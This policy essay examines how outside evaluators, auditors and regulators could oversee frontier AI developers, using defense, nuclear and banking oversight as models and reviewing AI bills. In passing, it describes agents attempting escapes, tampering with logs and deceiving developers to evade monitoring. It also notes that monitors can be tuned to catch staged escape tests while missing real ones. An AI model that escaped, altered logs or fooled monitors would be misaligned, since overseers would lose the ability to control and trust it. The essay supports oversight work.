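The critics are right about the pledge, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no Slack access would struggle to do their job. Zvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main task. Even so, he and Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had doubts about OpenAI's restructuring, consider the projects a worthwhile first step. The projects' terms are also better than METR's were in June, since at least Apollo and Transluce can publicly describe the limits on their work.

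### A fuller design for private audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) is the most complete plan for how private audits could work. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), it was the founding framework of AVERI, an organization led by Miles Brundage, who used to run OpenAI's policy research. Its 47 co-authors included people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

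In this design, an auditor checks whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to nonpublic information. The auditor examines the whole organization as well as its models, and considers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, information security and wider social harms.

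Brundage and his co-authors define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Each higher level gives auditors more access and requires less trust in the company. At level 4, auditors continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if it is trying to deceive them. Level 1 is the proposed baseline for frontier developers, and level 2 is the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

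OpenAI's pilots look closest to level 1, and may fall short of it because each covers a narrow subject. METR's work at Anthropic could reach a higher level if its access matches an employee's. A scale like this would stop companies from using the same words for a six-week pilot and a permanent audit.

New techniques could make some of the tests more secure. MINT Lab describes one arrangement in which, according to Google DeepMind researchers, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Hiding the prompts stops a developer from training a model to pass a particular test, but it doesn't help an evaluator find a missing log.

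The levels also don't give anyone the power to demand an audit. They would be more useful in a contract, because an arbitrator could decide whether an audit had met the published requirements for level 2 but would struggle to decide whether a company had provided "deep access".

### What contract law adds

Altman's pledge was probably not a contract. American courts usually enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return or reasonably relied on it. A signed agreement gives the evaluator a right to sue, and the two sides can strengthen that right in several ways:

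- **Agreed damages** fix in advance what the company owes if it breaks the agreement. Transluce would need this because it works without pay. If OpenAI ended its pilot after two weeks, Transluce would have trouble proving that it had lost any money.
- **Escrow** means that a third party holds the money and pays it out under agreed rules, so the company can't withhold payment during a dispute.
- **A fixed term** protects an evaluator from early termination, much as it would protect an overseer whom the company employs.
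- **Arbitration of redactions** lets a neutral expert read a disputed passage in private and decide within days whether it contains a real secret. Courts overturn arbitrators' decisions only on narrow grounds. Under Transluce's terms, by contrast, disputes go to OpenAI's executives and the Foundation's committee, so nobody independent of OpenAI decides them.

Contract law helps a company protect its secrets more than it helps an evaluator discover them. Courts often order people not to reveal a trade secret, because money can't make it secret again, so an evaluator who publishes too much may face such an order. But when a company breaks a promise to cooperate with an evaluator, courts usually award money instead of ordering the company to continue, especially if a judge would have to supervise the work for months.

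A rich company might choose to pay damages for breaching its contract with an outside evaluator, just as it might pay off an overseer on its own staff. Setting the damages very high might not help, because courts can refuse to enforce a penalty here too.

Outsiders usually can't enforce the contract unless the two sides intended to give them that right. For example, if OpenAI broke an agreement to let Apollo interview an engineer, a member of the public harmed by an escaped model could not sue over that breach. The company and the evaluator can also agree to change almost any term, and an evaluator that hopes for more work may accept a change that weakens its position.

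### Five clauses and a company that wants to leave

A stronger agreement would need at least one clause for each of the five supports.

| Support | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Control of money | The company pays for the full term in advance, into escrow. If it ends the agreement without cause, the remaining money funds other independent evaluators. |
| Subpoena | The evaluator may inspect any record about the company's models and interview any employee in private. An arbitrator rules on refusals within five working days. |
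| Penalties for lying | A senior executive signs each formal answer. If an answer is knowingly false, the company pays agreed damages and the evaluator may publish the correction. |
| Protection from dismissal | The term is three years. The company may end it early only after an arbitrator finds a serious breach, and access continues until then except where it creates an urgent security risk. |
| Independent appointment | The evaluator chooses its own staff. The company may object to a person only over security or a conflict of interest. A body independent of management chooses the next evaluator. |

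Suppose after nine months the evaluator finds that a company's monitoring system misses a third of escape attempts by the company's agents. The company plans to launch a new model in three weeks and wants to remove the evaluator.

The company would gain little by stopping payment to the evaluator, because the money is already in escrow. The escrow clause is the strongest of these terms, and it avoids the rule against punitive damages because the company is only paying for work in advance. But the evaluator still couldn't block the launch, because it controls only its own funding, not the company's.

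The company could then refuse to hand over the monitoring records. The arbitrator might order it to produce them within a week, and the evaluator could ask a court to enforce that order. This would work against an open refusal, although the records might still arrive after the launch, but not if managers concealed that the records existed. Former employees and suppliers would not have to answer.

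An executive who has to sign the answers might answer very narrowly or refuse to sign. The evaluator could publish the refusal, which would embarrass the company just before a launch.

The company would most likely accuse the evaluator of a leak. It could then cut off access to the affected systems, claiming urgency, and argue about the cutoff until it had released the model. The contract should therefore require the arbitrator to review any emergency cutoff within two days. If the company locked the evaluator out and paid damages, the clause would make the launch more expensive but would not delay it.

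The company could also object to every evaluator who understood the monitoring system, claiming a security risk each time. An arbitrator could reject weak objections, but the team might lose its best people for several weeks. When the three years ended, the independent body could reappoint the same evaluator, but the company could decline to sign a new contract with anyone.

The company could remove all five clauses by offering the evaluator a larger contract in exchange for dropping them. A clause forbidding amendments would not prevent this, because the two sides could agree to remove that clause too. A third party would need the right to refuse such changes. OpenAI already has an agreement with California's attorney general, who could ask to add the evaluators' terms to it. OpenAI and its evaluators could not then drop those terms on their own.

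## Industries where law already places overseers inside private firms

A contract between a company and its evaluator can fail because the two are free to rewrite it together. In three American industries, the government prevents this by signing the agreement or by setting the overseer's powers in law. Defense contractors with foreign owners, nuclear power plants and banks are mostly private businesses, but they can't freely choose, dismiss or shut out the people who check them. Each needs something only the government can give: a security clearance, an operating license, or a charter with deposit insurance.

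### Directors whom the Pentagon approves

A foreign-owned company can do classified work for the United States only if the government is satisfied that the owner can't reach the secrets or disrupt the work. Federal regulations (eCFR) offer several ways to arrange this. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a minority of the seats on the board, and outside directors approved by the government monitor its decisions. Under a proxy agreement, the owner surrenders most of its control to US citizens called proxy holders, according to *Mitigation Agreements* by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon agency that runs the system. About 400 firms, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce and Siemens, had such arrangements when Verstein (2018) studied them in *The Corporate Governance of National Security*.

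DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a template contract, sets out how the proxy holders get their seats:

1. The foreign owner nominates at least three people. They must be US citizens living in the country, qualify for a security clearance, and have had no earlier dealings with the company or its owner.
2. DCSA approves or rejects each nominee.
3. The proxy holders join the company's board and can appoint or remove the other directors.
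4. When one of them leaves, the others nominate a successor. The owner can veto two candidates without giving a reason. If DCSA approves the third, the owner can stop the appointment only by appealing to DCSA.

The owner makes the first choice, much as Anthropic's executives picked their first trustees, but here a government agency can refuse it.

Proxy holders may see more of the company than its owner can, because they hold clearances at the company's level and have a director's access to its records, while the owner is largely shut out of classified work. They also sit on a government security committee with any directors who are cleared company officers. This committee must make sure that the company promptly investigates security violations and reports them to the government. The company can't replace its security officer without the consent of the committee's chair, so the arrangement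 also protects the officer, an ordinary employee, from dismissal.

The template requires proxy holders to put the US national interest first, and to serve the company and its shareholders where that is consistent with it. The owner can remove a proxy holder on its own authority only for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and must tell DCSA 20 days in advance. It needs DCSA's permission to remove one for breaking the agreement. The company pays the proxy holders, but nobody may change their terms of pay while they serve.

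The protection from removal comes from the contract, since the federal rule doesn't mention removal. One government negotiator told Verstein that the "real" template was the one on his own computer. Even so, the contract is much harder to escape than an evaluator's. Only DCSA can terminate it, and any amendment needs the government's signature. If the company breaks the agreement, the government can move the company's classified contracts to a competitor at the company's expense, revoke its clearance, or bar it from federal contracts.

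### Secure directors who do little

Strong protection from dismissal can also keep poor overseers in place. People in the industry told Verstein that proxy holders and outside directors often kept their jobs despite performing badly, and one described the posts as "lifetime appointments". A retired senior officer on one board could not use a laptop. The template requires proxy holders to attend only half their official meetings.

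The Pentagon's Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, wrote in *Partnering With Outside Directors & Proxy Holders To Strengthen FOCI Boards* (2018) that these directors must "serve multiple masters", because they owe duties to the owner as well as the government. It concluded that their roles could be "significantly strengthened". It planned to require training and regular evaluations, and to give directors who could no longer do the job a chance to respond before withdrawing its approval.

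*Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) lists removing a troublesome outside director among the practical difficulties for companies, because the director may complain to the government about improper control. The ability to make such a complaint is a large part of an overseer's value.

Verstein thought the program's security results were mixed, but he could not measure them because the government would not give him a list of the companies or directors. He did find evidence of the program's cost. In 1992 Thomson-CSF, a company owned mostly by the French government, agreed to pay $450 million for the missile division of LTV, a bankrupt American firm. Thomson expected to keep a few directors, but withdrew when the government pushed for a proxy agreement that would leave it with none. The next offer was $65 million lower. Investors in an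 AI developer would presumably also pay less for shares that gave them no control.

### Employee-level access at nuclear plants

OpenAI's critics complained that its evaluators had not received "employee-like access", and the company replied that embedded evaluation had no agreed standards yet. Nuclear regulation has used almost the same phrase as "employee-like access" for more than 40 years to impose a legal duty.

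The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear plants. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections* requires the plant to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once they have shown identification and met the usual security and safety requirements. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

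The NRC added the comparison with employees after commenters on the draft rule recommended it, according to an agency document. An inspector later questioned the procedures at the Point Beach plant in Wisconsin, and NRC lawyers took the view in 1980 that a plant could require an escort for visiting inspectors in vital, radiation and contamination areas but had to let them go everywhere else alone. AI companies and evaluators will have similar arguments about access to training systems and model weights, and nobody currently has the authority to settle them.

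The information a nuclear company gives the NRC, and the records the NRC requires it to keep, must also be complete and accurate in all material respects. If the company finds information with significant implications for public safety, it must notify the NRC within two working days, even if no other rule requires it to. A prosecution for concealment requires a specific duty to disclose, such as this one. The NRC can fine a company more than $300,000 a day for each violation and ban individuals from nuclear work, and willful violations can be crimes.

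The NRC can also issue subpoenas and order a reactor to shut down. Its money comes mainly from fees on the companies it regulates, although Congress approves its budget each year. A plant can't cut an inspector's pay or end their assignment.

Inspectors have less protection from political pressure. President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025, and *Slaughter* makes such dismissals much harder to challenge. Trump had also ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations, with final rules due in November 2026. The access rule was still in place in February, according to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations.

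### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the high-pressure water.

Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout and could go wherever its employees could. Boric acid and rust had been clogging equipment inside the reactor building for years, but the inspectors didn't connect what they saw with damage to the lid. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that NRC staff had known about signs of leakage and corrosion but had not understood how serious they were.

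NRC headquarters also had a chance to act. After cracked nozzles turned up at other plants in 2001, its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of the year. The company wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that the NRC's wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced this decision. He also found that the NRC seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, although the legal standard was reasonable assurance of safety. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism.

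The company had also given the NRC false information about its earlier inspections of the lid. It paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and paid the NRC a $5.45 million fine. Juries convicted two former employees, neither of whom went to prison. These penalties were much stronger than any that an embedded evaluator can call on, but they came years after the NRC had relied on the false statements.

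### Bank examiners and their fees

Bank examiners have the widest legal powers of the three kinds of overseer. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, can examine "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Federal bank regulators can also issue subpoenas and examine outside companies that perform certain services for a bank, such as data processing. A director of an AI developer has no such power to examine the developer's cloud provider.

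Corruptly obstructing a bank examination is a federal crime punishable by up to five years in prison, and falsifying a bank's records to deceive an examiner is punishable by up to 30 years. Banks can show regulators confidential legal advice without losing the right to withhold it from others, which removes one common reason to refuse regulators' requests.

The OCC charges each national bank a fee twice a year, based mainly on the bank's size, and the fees pay for nearly all of the agency's work. A bank with a poor rating pays a surcharge of 50% or 100%. Because this funding doesn't depend on annual appropriations, the OCC can plan ahead and pay its specialists more than most federal agencies can. Banks pay for their own supervision, as Anthropic pays for Faculty's evaluation, but they don't negotiate the price or choose the examiner.

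But a bank can sometimes choose which agency receives the fee, which has weakened supervision. Before 2011, savings banks had their own federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to that office in 2007. Washington Mutual, the office's largest bank, supplied as much as 15% of its revenue. After Washington Mutual failed in 2008, in the largest bank failure in American history, two government inspectors general found that examiners had repeatedly identified the bank's weaknesses without making it correct them. They could not show that the fees had caused this, but the office had a financial reason to avoid driving the bank away. Congress later abolished the office.

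Examiners may also hope to work for the banks they oversee. Federal law bars some senior examiners who recently led a bank's supervision from taking paid work with that bank for a year after they leave the government. No equivalent rule covers AI evaluators, although AI developers are among the most attractive employers in their field.

### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open warnings

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The bank had put much of their money into long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, had found many of the bank's weaknesses before it failed. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks.

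The Federal Reserve's own review, published the following month, blamed the bank's managers first. But it also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not forced it to fix the problems they did find. In August 2022, supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal, nonpublic enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

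As at Davis-Besse, overseers who could have demanded changes waited for stronger proof, partly out of concern for the cost to the company. An AI evaluator who finds weak but worrying evidence three weeks before a product launch would face the same pressure with much less authority.

Supervisory findings are confidential, which made the bank's position worse because depositors and investors did not know about the 31 warnings and could not press the managers to deal with them. The NRC, by contrast, publishes most of its inspection reports. Keeping inspection findings confidential would address AI companies' concerns about trade secrets, but the public would then depend on the inspectors' willingness to act.

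### The five supports in each industry

Each industry supplies most of the supports, by a different route.

| Support | Foreign-owned defense contractors | Nuclear plants | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of money | Yes, by contract: proxy holders run the business, and the government can withdraw classified work | Yes, by license: the NRC can stop operations; fees fund inspection | Yes, by charter and statute: regulators can restrict growth or close the bank; fees fund the OCC |
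| Subpoena | Partly: directors can see company records, but can't compel outsiders | Yes, by statute, as well as direct access | Yes, by statute, including some suppliers |
| Penalties for lying | Yes: federal criminal law and loss of contracts | Yes: accuracy rule, fines, bans and criminal law | Yes: specific crimes as well as general law |
| Protection from dismissal | Yes, by contract with the government | Yes against the plant; weaker against the president | Yes against the bank; weaker against the president |
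| Independent appointment | Partly: the owner proposes the first proxy holders and the government approves them | Yes: the NRC assigns its own staff | Yes: the regulator assigns its own staff, though a bank may be able to change regulator |

The overseers at defense contractors are the closest match for a company board, because they are private citizens who help run the business. Nuclear and bank inspectors are government employees, so they resemble an inspector general with the added power to enforce recommendations.

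### What an AI developer can do without

A US developer doesn't need a federal license to train or run an AI model, and the largest developers earn far more from private customers than from the government. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms even when the department threatened its other business. A foreign-owned missile maker that refused under the same threat would lose most of its customers.

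Verstein suggested that the government might extend its system of approved directors to domestic military contractors. If it did this with AI developers, a company could put its classified projects in a subsidiary with its own approved board and leave its main research outside. The Defense Department would also be an awkward choice to approve directors, because its template makes it the final interpreter of the agreement, and in 2026 it wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on its model. Directors chosen to protect military secrets might also do little about a model that escapes its test environment.

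State officials had a better opportunity in 2025, when OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. They could have asked for the power to approve the appointment and removal of some directors, as DCSA does. They may get another chance if OpenAI wants to change its governance before listing its shares. A license requirement for the most capable models would give the government lasting power of this kind, but Congress would have to create it.

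### Inspectors who know what they are looking at

The inspectors at Davis-Besse had better access than any of OpenAI's evaluators, but access alone was not enough. They also needed to know that rust on a filter could mean damage to the reactor. In an AI company, the equivalent warning sign might be a small change in how a model explains its reasoning, which a visitor could easily overlook.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* summarizes the argument some people make that government inspectors could never keep up, because agencies understand these systems less well than the companies building them and fixed rules can't keep pace with the technology. The first problem is partly about money. A fee of 0.1% of revenue would raise about $67 million a year from Anthropic alone at its third-quarter rate, enough to pay for more than 130 inspectors at $500,000 each a year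 in salary and support. The government would still have to find them in a small field, and a developer could offer the best ones much more.

Pay also doesn't show who is competent. Partnership on AI recommends that bodies overseeing AI assessors regularly test the assessors' skills, keep public registers of members and publish the outcomes of disciplinary cases. In the foreign-ownership program, directors with distinguished careers were not always useful, which is why such checks need to continue after appointment.

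### Standards, and what happens when a company misses them

Inspectors at a nuclear plant or a bank can compare what they find with written limits. Davis-Besse's license prohibited it from operating with any leak through the walls of the reactor's cooling system, and banks must hold a minimum amount of capital. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, and there is no agreed standard for how reliable a monitoring system must be before a company gives its agents more freedom. The levels in the January 2026 auditing proposal describe how thorough an audit is, not whether a model is safe enough to run.

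Even without agreement on what is safe, a law could require complete incident records, prompt reports of escapes and employee-level access for inspectors, because none of these depends on a particular kind of model. Inspectors could also check whether a company keeps the promises in its own framework. A company could respond by promising less, so the law would have to set a minimum.

The two failures also suggest that a standard should state what happens when the evidence is unclear. At Davis-Besse, the company got the benefit of the doubt. An AI rule could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, so that a team that can't show its monitoring works would be barred from expanding what its agents are allowed to do.

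In 1991, Congress tried to stop bank supervisors from delaying action by requiring them to take certain steps as a bank's capital falls, and in most cases to close the bank within 90 days once almost no capital is left. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose official capital figure left out most of the losses on its bonds, so it looked well capitalized until it failed. A similar rule for AI companies might suspend agents' internet access whenever monitors miss more than a tenth of staged escape attempts. The developer could tune its monitors to catch the staged attempts and still miss real ones, so inspectors would have to design the tests themselves and keep changing them.

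## What AI laws and bills would supply

Federal statutes give inspectors their powers over nuclear plants and banks, but none gives anyone comparable powers over AI developers. Several states and the European Union have passed laws that supply some of the five supports. A bill in Congress would supply more, but under it developers would still hire the people who check them.

### State laws on incidents and audits

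California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The largest must also send that office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, which should give state officials some information about work the public can't see.

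The definition of an incident includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI could argue that the breach of Hugging Face did not qualify under this category. A separate category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might have qualified under it.

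SB 53 doesn't let the officials who read these reports inspect a company, test a model or stop a release. California's attorney general can seek fines, and he can use his general subpoena power, as he did against OpenAI in September.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has similar rules but a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by adding annual audits from 2028, which give someone a legal reason to open the company's files instead of waiting for a report. For example, an auditor who saw an incident report numbered 31 could ask for the other 30.

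### California's and Connecticut's voluntary verifiers

The legislature's record shows that California's SB 813, a bill on independent verification organizations, passed, although AI Frontiers reported that it had failed. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists it as Chapter 179 of the state's 2026 statutes, dated September 9, and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text with the governor's approval on the same day. The Senate had agreed to the last amendments by 37 votes to none.

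AI Frontiers was describing a version that would have shielded developers from lawsuits, and that idea did fail. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarized an early draft as giving civil immunity for harm from AI models that a private body had certified. The final law states only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Early drafts also had the elected attorney general select the private bodies, while the final law gives that job to the Government Operations Agency, which answers to the governor.

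The agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by January 1, 2028. Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but those that do may pay it at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may audit an AI system's controls for compliance with state law. They may not look for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier draft would have barred them from working for the company for a year afterwards, much like the federal rule for senior bank examiners, but legislators dropped that restriction. If an auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove them from its register and refer the case to the attorney general.

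Governor Gavin Newsom wanted to move faster. On September 18 he ordered the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, which gives both May and December 2027 as the new deadline for the register. He also asked for recommendations by November 16, 2026, on three larger steps:

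- placing verifiers inside frontier developers
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government would verify
- extending incident reports to cover loss of control, which could close the gap in SB 53

Newsom leaves office in January, so any new legislation will need his successor's support.

Connecticut has a similar voluntary scheme. Its consumer protection department may approve up to five verification organizations in a pilot lasting several years, and a company certified by one of them gets some help in court but not full protection. In both states, AI companies choose whether to be checked by an organization the government has approved.

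### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents from a developer. If the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code.

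The Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a demand faces the same maximum fine as one that gives the Commission false information.

No developer can choose, pay or dismiss the Commission's evaluators, so the Act supplies the two supports that American AI laws mostly lack. But the Commission can't question a developer's former employees under oath. The Act also applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market, and it largely exempts research and testing before then. The Commission might therefore have little power over an unreleased model that a company runs only on its own computers in California.

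### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the matter, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

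No court can enforce the accord, though Trump called it "morally binding". CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* describes it as a voluntary agreement to "self-police". The companies can choose their auditors, limit what those auditors see and replace them. The accord may help mainly because a company that has publicly accepted outside audits will find it harder to argue against Congress requiring them.

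### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would replace voluntary checks with compulsory ones. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes tiers based on a developer's revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, with heavier duties for developers in higher tiers.

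| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None, but must report incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and a licensed verifier |

The annual auditor would check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, which none of OpenAI's four evaluators will do. The verifier would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough, including for models used only internally.

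A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the rules for licensing verifiers and grant the licenses. Applicants would have to explain their methods and show that they are independent of the AI industry. Accenture might have difficulty showing its independence because it sells services built on Claude.

The bill requires the developer to "retain" a licensed verifier, so the developer would choose the verifier and presumably pay for it. The bill prohibits developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's results, but the text the U.S. House of Representatives received has no matching rule for verifiers. The Under Secretary must write rules on conflicts of interest and could include a similar ban for verifiers.

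A developer must give its verifier prompt access to unredacted records, systems and staff, as far as the assessment reasonably requires. It may impose security rules only if they are narrowly designed to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Refusing access could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The verifier can't sue, but it can refer a violation to the US attorney general and to state attorneys general who have joined the scheme. Those officials can ask a court to order access. Former employees and suppliers would have no obligations to the verifier.

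Including the states matters because congressional committees have often depended on a Justice Department that chose not to act. However, a state could not sue over a violation while a federal case over the same violation was pending, so a weak federal case could delay a stronger state one.

**Who reads the reports.** A verifier would have to send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not soften the findings before the government saw them. OpenAI had the chance to do that with the Hugging Face investigation. The developer would publish a redacted version within 30 days. If a federal or participating state attorney general thought the developer had removed too much, the Under Secretary could read the full report and decide.

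Under the bill, verifiers would judge a model's risks acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh them. This is an unusual standard, since a nuclear inspector doesn't have to weigh a reactor leak against the value of electricity. A verifier who expected a model to speed up medical research could accept a substantial chance of disaster, and two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests.

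### A warning three weeks before a launch

The evaluator in the earlier contract example, who found a faulty monitoring system three weeks before a launch, had no way to stop the launch. Under the bill, a verifier who made the same discovery and decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held would start this process:

1. By day 7, the verifier sends a supplemental report to the Under Secretary and the developer.
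2. By day 14, the developer describes what it has done or plans to do.
3. By day 21, the day of the launch, the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By day 28, the developer sends its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary.

The Under Secretary would know about the problem two weeks before the launch, but the developer's formal answer might not arrive until a week after the launch. None of these steps would delay the launch. The bill requires the developer to respond to recommendations but not to carry them out, although the Under Secretary's regulations might require that.

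If the verifier decides that the model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", a much faster procedure applies, and the verifier must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. An imminent catastrophic risk is a present or impending risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The secretary could issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, without advance notice if the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of that request. The secretary could then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding. The developer could not normally challenge the provisional order in court until a final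 order replaced it.

Emergency orders would be harder to evade than most contract clauses because they would normally cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. The secretary would have to send each order to four congressional committees within three days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, only about 5% of Anthropic's daily revenue at its third-quarter rate. Court orders and the possible prison sentence for willful violations would be stronger deterrents.

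The main difficulty is the word "imminent". A faulty monitor makes disaster more likely, but a verifier might not be able to show that one is close. The nuclear regulators at Davis-Besse also had signs of danger but waited for proof. The bill would be more useful if it also let the government delay a launch for a few weeks when a verifier had found a serious weakness that the developer had not yet fixed.

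### Keeping the verifier and its supervisor independent

The bill sets no minimum term for a verifier and doesn't limit a developer's reasons for replacing one, so a developer could drop a verifier soon after it wrote a harsh report. The government would still have the report, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time, but other verifiers would notice that the developer had replaced the first one. Requiring the government's permission for some removals, as the Pentagon does for proxy holders, would fix much of this problem.

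Licensing provides some counterweight. The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to have unacceptable risks, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer failed to act on its advice. A verifier therefore has a reason to put problems in writing. But the bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct, so carelessness alone would not be enough.

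The Under Secretary would also lack independence. The commerce secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, whereas the Senate confirms many inspectors general. The secretary could ignore the Under Secretary's advice on emergency orders. After *Slaughter*, Congress may be unable to protect the Under Secretary from dismissal, but it could still require Senate confirmation.

If the secretary did nothing about an imminent catastrophic risk, the bill would bar every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on that ground. The president could replace the secretary, but that takes time. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have criticized the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not acting sooner against a chip buyer suspected of smuggling. The department's spokesman said it had followed proper procedure. House Democrats are also examining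 whether Nvidia holdings associated with Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. Even if these concerns prove unfounded, an official who promotes an industry's sales has a reason to hesitate before restricting its products.

An Under Secretary who opposed the scheme could also stall it. A developer need not hire a verifier until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for clients, so if the government licensed nobody, the requirement would never begin. A lack of money could cause similar delays. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill's June draft would have put oversight in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an existing Commerce Department office, with $300 million over three years. The July version includes no such funding, only fees to cover the cost of registering developers.

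### The November revision

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's Republican author, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join other AI measures in a package for a vote in December.

The bill's July text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. The office of Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-author, said this clause targeted SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. After the November elections, Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that her version would override only state AI laws that are weaker than the federal rules. States could then keep stricter rules, which would also give them some protection if the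 federal official in charge does little.

The revision would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Audits could be valuable because much of this work happens before any release.

Obernolte had not accepted the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The July bill will lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so she would have to introduce her version again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but with 56 senators they would need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

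### Should developers hire their own referees?

AI Frontiers objects that a verifier whose income comes from developers has a financial reason to be lenient. Developers can compare verifiers before signing with one, and the strictest may get the least work, so the danger exists even if everyone behaves honestly.

Defenders of the model see competition as an advantage. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Dean Ball, another supporter, compares his version to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned the idea into model legislation. Supporters expect private verifiers to understand the technology better than an agency would and to improve their methods to win clients.

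Competition will reward better methods only if developers want them. A good verifier finds more problems, which makes it more useful to a company that wants to fix them but less attractive to one that wants to launch next month. The government would have to catch and punish lax verifiers often enough to offset the demand for them. This would be hard because serious failures are rare and few people in the field can check another expert's work.

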